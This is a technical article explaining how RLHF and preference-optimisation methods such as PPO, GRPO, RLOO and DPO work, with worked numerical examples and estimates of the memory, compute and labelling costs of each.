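# RLHF and preference-optimisation algorithms in practice: compute, system design and reproducibility

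## How the main algorithms work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it follow instructions. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF turns those comparisons into a training signal. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it for summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, extended it to a broad range of instructions.

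Tuning now uses two families of algorithm. One generates responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), REINFORCE and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) all work this way. The other uses no reward model and applies a loss directly to pairs of responses that people have already compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of these direct alignment algorithms. Most of the methods share the same or a similar objective, but they differ in how many networks a training run has to hold in memory, whether it generates text during training, and how many settings a second team would have to match to repeat the result.

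### From demonstrations to a reward model

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example small enough to follow through the whole pipeline. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response, the polite reply, suggests acknowledging the delay, giving a reason and naming a new deadline. The other, the curt reply, tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. (The scores and probabilities attached to these replies from here on are illustrative, not measurements.)

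Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers, and the model learns to give each token of those answers a higher probability. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually becomes the reference model, and later stages limit how far the model being trained drifts from it.

Next, the fine-tuned model produces several responses to a prompt and labellers rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt across 33,000 prompts, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the example, the labeller prefers the polite reply, so the dataset gains one entry $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

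A reward model then learns to reproduce these choices. It is typically the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

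Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. If the polite reply ($y_w$) and the curt reply ($y_l$) both start with a score of 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Once the polite reply scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, the prediction rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to each score would change neither. DPO relies on this property.

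The model assumes that one scale can rank every response. Zeng and colleagues show how this can fail even when every labeller is consistent. If three people each rank A, B and C in a different order, majorities of two to one can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

### The shared objective

The language model under training is the policy. Its task is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

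$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a set $\mathcal D$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to that response. The reference model's probability is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: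 the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the polite and curt replies were the only two possible, the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and $\beta$ were 1. The polite reply gets a weight of $0.4e^{2.0} \approx 2.96$ and the curt one $0.6e^{0.5} \approx 0.99$, so $Z$ is about 3.94 and the best policy gives the polite reply 75% of the time. With $\beta = 10$ that share barely moves from the reference, to 44%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the curt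 reply all but disappears.

A real model can produce too many responses for anyone to compute the sum in $Z(x)$. PPO and similar algorithms approach the solution by trial and error, while DPO rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). When PPO trains a language model, each iteration begins with rollouts, in which the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch and the system stores the probability the policy assigned to each token as it was generated. The reward model then scores each finished response. Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, $-\beta(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the last token's reward also includes the score.

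A reward of 2.0 is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy usually receives on that prompt. A second trained network, the critic, estimates this by predicting, at each token, the reward still to come. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic from the reward model. In the two-reply example, with the policy still identical to the reference, a perfect critic would predict $0.4\times2.0 + 0.6\times0.5 = 1.1$ before the first token. The advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, which is $+0.9$ for the polite reply and $-0.6$ for the curt one. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the response makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

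PPO in fact computes an advantage for every token. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward that arrives with that token. The usual recipe, generalised advantage estimation, works backwards from the end of the response, with $V$ and $\hat A$ set to zero beyond the last token:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}, \quad\text{where}\quad \delta_t = (r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}) - V_t.$$

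Each $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward changed when the policy wrote one token. If the critic's prediction rises sharply as the reply starts to acknowledge the delay, those words get most of the credit. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to the critic's predictions, and a higher one gives more weight to the reward actually received. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives 0.95 as the usual setting for $\lambda$.

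Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version that generated the batch. Tokens that have become more likely since then count for more, and tokens that have become less likely count for less. The same correction serves systems that generate and train at the same time, where rollouts may come from an outdated copy of the weights.

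Left alone, the ratio can run away and produce destructively large updates. PPO therefore maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

often with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Take a token in the polite reply that had probability 0.50 when the policy generated it. Once training has raised that to 0.60, the ratio is 1.2, the objective goes flat and the token gets no further push on this batch. A token in the curt reply with the same starting point stops at 0.40. The minimum makes the brake one-sided. If updates on other examples have dragged the polite token's ratio down to 0.7, clipping does not apply and the gradient still pulls it back up.

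The original evidence for clipping was modest. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model. Clipping at 0.2 gave a normalised score of 0.82, compared with $-0.39$ with no limit on the update and between 0.62 and 0.74 with a KL penalty against the previous policy. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, whereas the KL term in the shared objective limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

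Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts common practice at one to four gradient steps per batch. On the first step every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so a run that takes only one step per batch is ordinary policy-gradient training with a critic. "PPO" in a paper can therefore mean quite different procedures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses the name InstructGPT for models trained with a modified PPO, in which OpenAI mixed in gradients from the pre-training data to fix performance drops on public language benchmarks.

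### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient method. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the reward minus some baseline, with no clipping. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) builds the baseline from the policy's own output. It generates $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others:

$$\hat A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i\ne j} r_i.$$

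RLOO excludes each response's own reward from its baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. It doesn't use a critic, so it needs neither a critic loss nor a per-token advantage calculation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and the KL penalty is included in the reward for the whole response.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also replaces the critic with a group of responses but keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. Its advantage is

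$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses to one maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1, -1, -1, +1$. RLOO would give $+\tfrac23, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23, +\tfrac23$ for the same group. The formula in Lambert's lecture divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, but the accompanying code calls PyTorch's built-in function, which divides by $G-1$ by default and would give advantages of about $\pm0.87$. With a fixed group size this only rescales the update, but a learning rate copied from one implementation to the other would be applied to advantages of a different scale.

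Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. If only one response in four is right, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the correct response gets an advantage of $+1.73$. If all four are right, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, and Lambert shows that its advantages equal RLOO's up to the constant factor $G/(G-1)$.

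GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term rather than in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates it for each response as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is never negative and is zero when both models give the response the same probability. The report uses one importance ratio for the whole response, whereas the implementation in Lambert's lecture computes one per token and averages over the response's length.

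GRPO does without a critic, but it still needs a source of rewards. Although Zeng and colleagues describe it as needing no reward model, their pseudocode takes one as an input.

### DPO and its variants

DPO starts from the exact solution to the shared objective and turns it around:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi^*(y\mid x) &= \tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\\
r(x,y) &= \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\\
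r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) &= \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
\end{aligned}$$

The constant cancels in the third line. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, both responses answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

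$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This holds for the two replies. The best policy gave them probabilities of 0.749 and 0.251, and the reference gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The log-ratios are therefore $+0.63$ and $-0.87$, which differ by 1.5, as do the original scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Adding the missing constant, $\log Z \approx 1.37$, would raise both log-ratios by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged.

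Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with a larger weight when the policy's implicit rewards order the pair badly. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical, and falls to 0.18 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 1.5 higher than the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could make the model degenerate.

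DPO in this form is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset and generates no responses during training. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are online, since they learn from responses the policy generates during training. The loss alone does not determine whether a method is online, because a team can also run DPO online by generating new pairs with the current policy, having them labelled and running DPO again. An offline dataset may come from a model other than the one being tuned. When a team reuses public comparisons and has no access to the model that wrote the responses, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the preferred responses to obtain a suitable reference model.

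The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under its assumptions, but not that they produce the same policy on real data. Zeng and colleagues report a toy case with three possible responses. The reference model never gives the third, and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second response minimises the DPO loss, even if it puts most of its probability on the third, which is absent from the data. The RLHF objective rules out such a policy because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response the reference model cannot produce.

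Many variants alter the DPO loss, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set several of them side by side. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, so that the loss pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of rewarding an ever wider one:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb E\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

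Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, with a required margin $\gamma$ (unrelated to PPO's discount):

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, rather than on pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, which merges fine-tuning and preference training into one stage.

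### Learned and verifiable rewards

PPO, RLOO and GRPO can use a reward that doesn't come from a trained network. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a programming task has unit tests, a short program can compute the score, which is called a verifiable reward. In one scheme that Zeng and colleagues describe, from a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the program gave 1 point for the right format and $-1$ for the wrong one, then 2 points for an answer that fully matched, $-1.5$ for a partial mismatch and $-2$ for a missing or unreadable answer. No such program exists for the professor's email, because there is no correct answer to check its politeness against.

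Much published work on GRPO uses rewards of this kind, and its results do not automatically carry over to human preferences. The KL penalty is the clearest example. It is used partly because a reward model's errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training text. An answer checker also makes mistakes (bad code can pass thin tests), but it marks unusual correct solutions as reliably as ordinary ones. Lambert notes that many projects with verifiable rewards switch the penalty off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it from the objective. A stable run with verifiable rewards and no penalty is weak evidence that the same settings would be safe with a learned reward.

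Reward-model scores also behave differently from a checker's right-or-wrong scores. If a reward model gives four almost equally good replies 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of $+1, -1, -1, +1$, the same as for two right and two wrong answers to a maths problem. With a checker, those advantages reflect a real difference in correctness, but with a reward model they may reflect noise, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. The opposite problem, where every reply in a group gets the same score and there is no signal, is common with right-or-wrong rewards and rare with continuous ones.

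A checker also misses any quality it isn't designed to test. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, purely on rule-based rewards, and it mixed languages in its answers. The company then added supervised and preference-based stages to fix this. The arithmetic of an update, such as counting the networks it trains, is the same for rule-based and preference-based rewards. But findings about stability, the right amount of KL penalty or the ranking of algorithms under one kind of reward need to be tested separately under the other.

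### Models in each method

The table covers the final tuning stage with a learned reward, after the reward model has been trained. If the reward is verifiable, a program replaces the reward model. A run without a KL penalty does not need a reference model.

| Method | Models it trains | Models it only runs | Generates during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | Yes |
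| RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | No |
| IPO | Policy | Reference model | No |
| KTO | Policy | Reference model | No |
| SimPO | Policy | None | No |
| ORPO | Policy | None | No |

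## Memory and computation calculated for each algorithm

Anyone who knows which models a method trains and which it only runs can estimate the memory and computation it needs in advance. The example here is a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a reward model and a critic of the same size where the method uses them. Memory determines how many GPUs (the processors that do the training) a run needs, and the number of arithmetic operations sets a lower limit on how long the run takes.

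### Memory for the models

Large models usually train in mixed precision, with most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. A trained parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the two averages, or 16 in all. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its 16-bit weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

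PPO trains two models and runs two more, which takes 252 GB. GRPO and RLOO drop the critic and need 140 GB. DPO needs 126 GB for the policy and reference model, and SimPO needs 112 GB for the policy alone. Because DPO's dataset is fixed, a team can also reduce its memory to 112 GB by running the reference model over every response once, storing the log-probabilities and unloading the model. PPO and GRPO can't do this in advance because they generate their responses during training.

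Memory also depends on the type of reward. If a program checks the answers, GRPO's memory requirement falls to 126 GB, and removing the KL penalty as well lowers it to 112 GB, the same as SimPO. Memory figures from GRPO runs on mathematics are therefore too low for runs with a learned reward.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, use the same 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 bytes per frozen parameter, and also measured the effect of freezing a critic. For a 4-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs, this accounting predicts a saving of 7.0 GB per GPU. Reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU, and they attribute the extra 2.4 GB to intermediate results that a frozen critic does not need to store. Peak memory in actual use fell by only 3.1 GB, so the measurements only partly match the prediction.

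These totals assume that every model stays on the GPUs throughout. The stage-by-stage analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts only the policy and critic during PPO's training stage, so a system that unloads the other two models before that stage would peak at 224 GB.

The totals also omit other large items, including activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Activation memory grows with the number of tokens in a batch. *RAST* (2025) estimates that activations take 12–25 GB per GPU at contexts of around 2,048 tokens, even with gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them later. It adds 5–8 GB for other buffers. These figures are rules of thumb, and the same estimate wrongly includes a critic for GRPO.

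Online methods also need memory for generation. A model that writes one token at a time keeps a cache of the keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Besta and colleagues calculate its size as two numbers per token for each layer and each unit of width. A typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would use about 0.5 MB per token, or 34 GB for 64 simultaneous responses of 1,000 tokens each, prompt included. Models that share keys and values between attention heads need less.

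Generation often runs in a separate inference engine, which holds its own 14 GB copy of the policy. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used two GPUs for each online run and one for each offline run, and therefore reports no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

### Operations per prompt

$N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the length of a response in tokens. A forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so a full training pass takes about $6N$ per token. The figures in the table are for one prompt, one pass over the data and models of equal size, and they exclude the prompt's tokens.

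| Pass | PPO, one response | GRPO, eight responses | DPO, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $2NL$ | $16NL$ | none |
| Reference model | $2NL$ | $16NL$ | $4NL$ |
| Reward model | $2NL$ | $16NL$ | none |
| Critic's predictions | $2NL$ | none | none |
| Policy training | $6NL$ | $48NL$ | $12NL$ |
| Critic training | $6NL$ | none | none |
| **Total** | $20NL$ | $96NL$ | $16NL$ |

For responses of 500 tokens, $NL$ is 3.5 trillion, so a DPO pair takes 56 trillion operations, a PPO response 70 trillion and a GRPO group 336 trillion. GRPO takes fewer operations than PPO per response ($12NL$ against $20NL$), but more per prompt if PPO generates only one response. Li and colleagues ran PPO with eight responses per prompt, which would take $160NL$ operations here.

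In PPO and GRPO, generation and scoring happen only once per batch, so each extra epoch on that batch adds $12NL$ to PPO and $48NL$ to GRPO. Four epochs would bring PPO to $56NL$ and GRPO to $240NL$. DPO requires $16NL$ per epoch, or $12NL$ per epoch after an initial $4NL$ if the reference probabilities are stored. SimPO requires $12NL$ per epoch, with no initial computation.

Li and colleagues count 16 operations per parameter per token for a PPO step. Their count excludes generation, and their runs use neither a reward model nor a reference model. Unlike the table, their count includes a forward pass that recomputes the old policy's token probabilities. Adding this pass to the table would raise PPO to $22NL$ and GRPO to $112NL$. When a run takes only one gradient step per batch, the pass is redundant because the training pass computes the same probabilities.

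The $2N$ rule also leaves out the compute for attending to earlier tokens. In a model of width 4,096 with feed-forward layers four times as wide, Besta and colleagues' formula implies that this adds about 2% to a layer's compute at 1,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000. The rule is therefore adequate for ordinary chat responses but substantially underestimates the compute for long reasoning traces.

Raheja and Pochhi give training compute as a multiple of supervised fine-tuning, without showing a derivation: 4–8 for PPO, 1.5 for DPO, 1.2 for SimPO and 1.0 for ORPO. Fine-tuning on one response takes $6NL$, so the counts above give multiples of 3.3 for a PPO response, 2.7 for a DPO pair and 2.0 for a SimPO or ORPO pair. Part of the difference arises because a pair contains two responses. Per token, DPO takes 1.3 times as much compute as fine-tuning, and SimPO takes the same amount as fine-tuning.

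### Why the counts do not predict elapsed time

In the table, generating a response takes as much computation as scoring it with the reward model. In practice generation takes far longer, because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the policy has to finish each token before it can start the next. Besta and colleagues use "depth" to mean the longest chain of steps in a computation that must happen in order. A response of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 successive passes through the policy, and adding GPUs doesn't reduce that number. DPO training has no such chain because it doesn't generate responses.

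Each of those passes also uses the GPU inefficiently. An Nvidia A100 can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 2 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 billion operations to produce one token of one response, and these take 0.045 milliseconds. But the GPU must also read all 14 GB of weights, which takes 7 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Generating the 1,000-token response this way takes at least 7 seconds, whereas the arithmetic for scoring it in a single pass takes about 0.045 seconds.

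Batching recovers much of the loss because the GPU can read the weights once for many responses. In this example, about 150 simultaneous responses would be enough for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights. At 1,000 tokens each, however, their caches would fill 79 GB, which is more than the card has left after loading the weights. The GPU also has to read the caches.

Li and colleagues' timings show that generation can take a larger share of step time than its operation count suggests, even in a well-batched run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics using PPO, with 1,024 responses per step on eight A100s. Generation took 181 seconds, while forward passes over the same responses took 43 seconds for the policy and 38 for the critic. Generation accounted for 11% of the counted operations but 31% of the step time. Freezing the critic removed a third of the counted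 operations and cut the step from 582 to 421 seconds, or 28%. An answer checker supplied the reward in these runs. A learned reward model of equal size would presumably add another forward pass of about 40 seconds, and generation time would change with response length. Step time also depends on scheduling, since a system can score finished responses while it is still generating longer ones.

Operation counts can be a poor guide to training time even when training involves no generation. Xiaoyi Li's supervised fine-tuning runs with low-rank adapters took about 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters and about 330 minutes at 7 billion, about 27 times as long for a model little more than twice the size. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

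### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it, giving $W' = W + BA$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and determines the adapter's parameter count. In the 32-layer model above, rank-16 adapters on every linear layer have about 38 million parameters, which take 0.6 GB at 16 bytes each. The policy's memory falls from 112 GB to 14.6 GB.

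With LoRA, the reference model also needs almost no extra memory, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model. To fit PPO onto their A100s, Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, loaded one base model and represented the policy, critic and reward model as separate sets of adapters and output layers. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this reduces PPO's memory use from 252 GB to about 15 GB at rank 16, or 24 GB at rank 128.

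| Method | All state on the GPUs | Optimiser state in CPU memory | Rank-16 LoRA, one shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 84 GB | 15.3 GB |
| GRPO | 140 GB | 56 GB | 14.7 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 42 GB | 14.6 GB |
| SimPO | 112 GB | 28 GB | 14.6 GB |

When the models share a base, the choice of algorithm hardly affects the memory needed for model state. Activations and generation caches still need memory, and can take up most of the total. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used learned preference rewards, measured peak memory in the reinforcement-learning stage at 74–80% of that for full fine-tuning, a much smaller saving than you would expect from the table.

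LoRA saves less computation than memory. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and half carries gradients back through the layers. Frozen weights need only the second half, so the computation for a training pass falls from $6N$ to about $4N$. This matches Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, which puts LoRA at roughly 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted operations for a small control policy, not a language model, and found that LoRA reduced them by 43–50% in the backward pass and increased them by 0.6–7.3% in the forward pass.

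Generation and scoring take as much compute as before, so online methods benefit least. GRPO falls from $96NL$ to $80NL$, PPO from $20NL$ to $16NL$, DPO from $16NL$ to $12NL$ and SimPO from $12NL$ to $8NL$. By these counts, the online methods should run 1.2 to 1.25 times as fast. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured speedups of 1.15 to 1.24 times.

The savings are of little use if the resulting model is worse. Recent results are mostly favourable, though many come from mathematics:

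- *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which PPO with LoRA on LLaMA-7B matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning at human-feedback training.
- *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank-128 adapters reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The gap is about 1.6 points on a 30-question test, less than one question. Its memory figures conflict, with 34% of full fine-tuning in the text and a 72–73% reduction in a caption.
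- Xiaoyi Li compared the two at 3 billion parameters with preference pairs built from school mathematics problems. DPO scored 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% without, a smaller gap than the 4 points between two seeds of full fine-tuning. SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. Scores this low, which reflect badly formatted answers, would hide many differences.

Many teams never compare adapters with full fine-tuning, because they use adapters when they can't run full fine-tuning. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) skipped full PPO because of its "extreme cost". *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used GRPO with an answer checker on a single 48 GB GPU, which had too little memory for full fine-tuning, and limited its groups to eight responses to save memory. One proposed explanation for LoRA's good results is that reinforcement learning needs to change relatively little in the model. This may well hold for learned rewards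 too, since they, like answer checkers, give only one number per response, but results on mathematics don't establish it.

### Sharding, offloading and smaller reward models

Sharding divides the same total among GPUs. Split evenly over eight, PPO's 252 GB becomes 31.5 GB each and DPO's 126 GB becomes 15.8 GB, but the GPUs must communicate constantly. ZeRO shards in stages. ZeRO-2 divides gradients and optimiser state but leaves a full copy of the weights on every GPU, so PPO would need 80.5 GB per GPU if each also held both frozen models, slightly more than an 80 GB card can hold. ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well. Kutalev and Markoff, with their shared base and adapters, used ZeRO-2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and ZeRO-3 for a 29-billion-parameter one.

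Offloading moves data from the GPUs to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower to reach. Adam's averages and the master weights take 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so offloading them frees 84 GB of GPU memory per trained model. PPO saves the most because it trains two models. Besta and colleagues note that frozen models are also easy to offload or to store at lower precision. Storing the reward and reference models at 8 bits per weight would shrink them from 28 GB to 14 GB combined, but this saving is a small part of PPO's total memory.

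Shrinking only the reward model, from 7 billion to 1 billion parameters, helps equally little, saving 12 GB. Shrinking the critic, which teams often initialise from the reward model, saves more. If both have 1 billion parameters, PPO needs 144 GB and about $11.4NL$ operations per response, close to GRPO's 140 GB and $12NL$ with a full-sized reward model. Much of PPO's reputation for high memory and compute use therefore depends on assuming that the critic is as large as the policy.

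This risks a worse reward. Kutalev and Markoff argue that a reward model should be larger than the policy it judges, by analogy with image-generation systems that train a generator against a discriminator. They don't test this, and their shared-base design makes the two models the same size.

### Costs outside the training run

DPO's $16NL$ excludes the compute needed to create the preference pair. Generating both responses with a model of the policy's size adds $4NL$, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size adds another $4NL$. This brings the first epoch to $24NL$ per pair, more than PPO takes per response. Later epochs reuse the pair, and later experiments can too, which helps when a team tries many settings. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes more compute than a reward model because it also generates text.

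Kutalev and Markoff call human labelling the most expensive part of the process but give no price. They had about 200,000 pairs of responses, but most were of little direct use because other models had written them. A reward model trained on responses from various other models agreed with people on only 56% of pairs written by Kutalev and Markoff's own model, barely better than chance.

They then tried two ways of getting suitable pairs for DPO. In one, they pooled their data with a large public dataset and kept the pairs whose responses had a high enough probability under their model. This required forward passes but no new labels, and left about 380,000 pairs. In the other, their model wrote new responses, three people judged each pair, and the team kept the roughly 11,000 pairs on which all three agreed. Models trained on either dataset beat the starting model 64 to 36 in side-by-side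 comparisons, compared with 57 to 43 for the original 200,000 pairs. Across ten task types, the filtered dataset caused slight losses on two and the smaller dataset caused none. These were single runs with different training settings, so they only suggest that a few well-matched labels can replace many poorly matched ones.

The 11,000 pairs required at least 33,000 judgements, which would cost $3,300 at an assumed ten cents each. One of Xiaoyi Li's DPO runs at 7 billion parameters, with LoRA and a different dataset, took about 6 GPU-hours, or $18 at the paper's rate of $3 an hour. On these numbers, labels would cost far more than training, so a cheaper algorithm would barely reduce the total.

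Labelling with a model is cheaper than using human labellers, but the labels need checking. When Kutalev and Markoff asked GPT-4 and their own 29-billion-parameter model to choose the better response, the choices matched human ones about half the time, no better than guessing. Both models are now old, so the result doesn't show that current models label badly, but it is a reason to compare a model's choices with people's on a sample.

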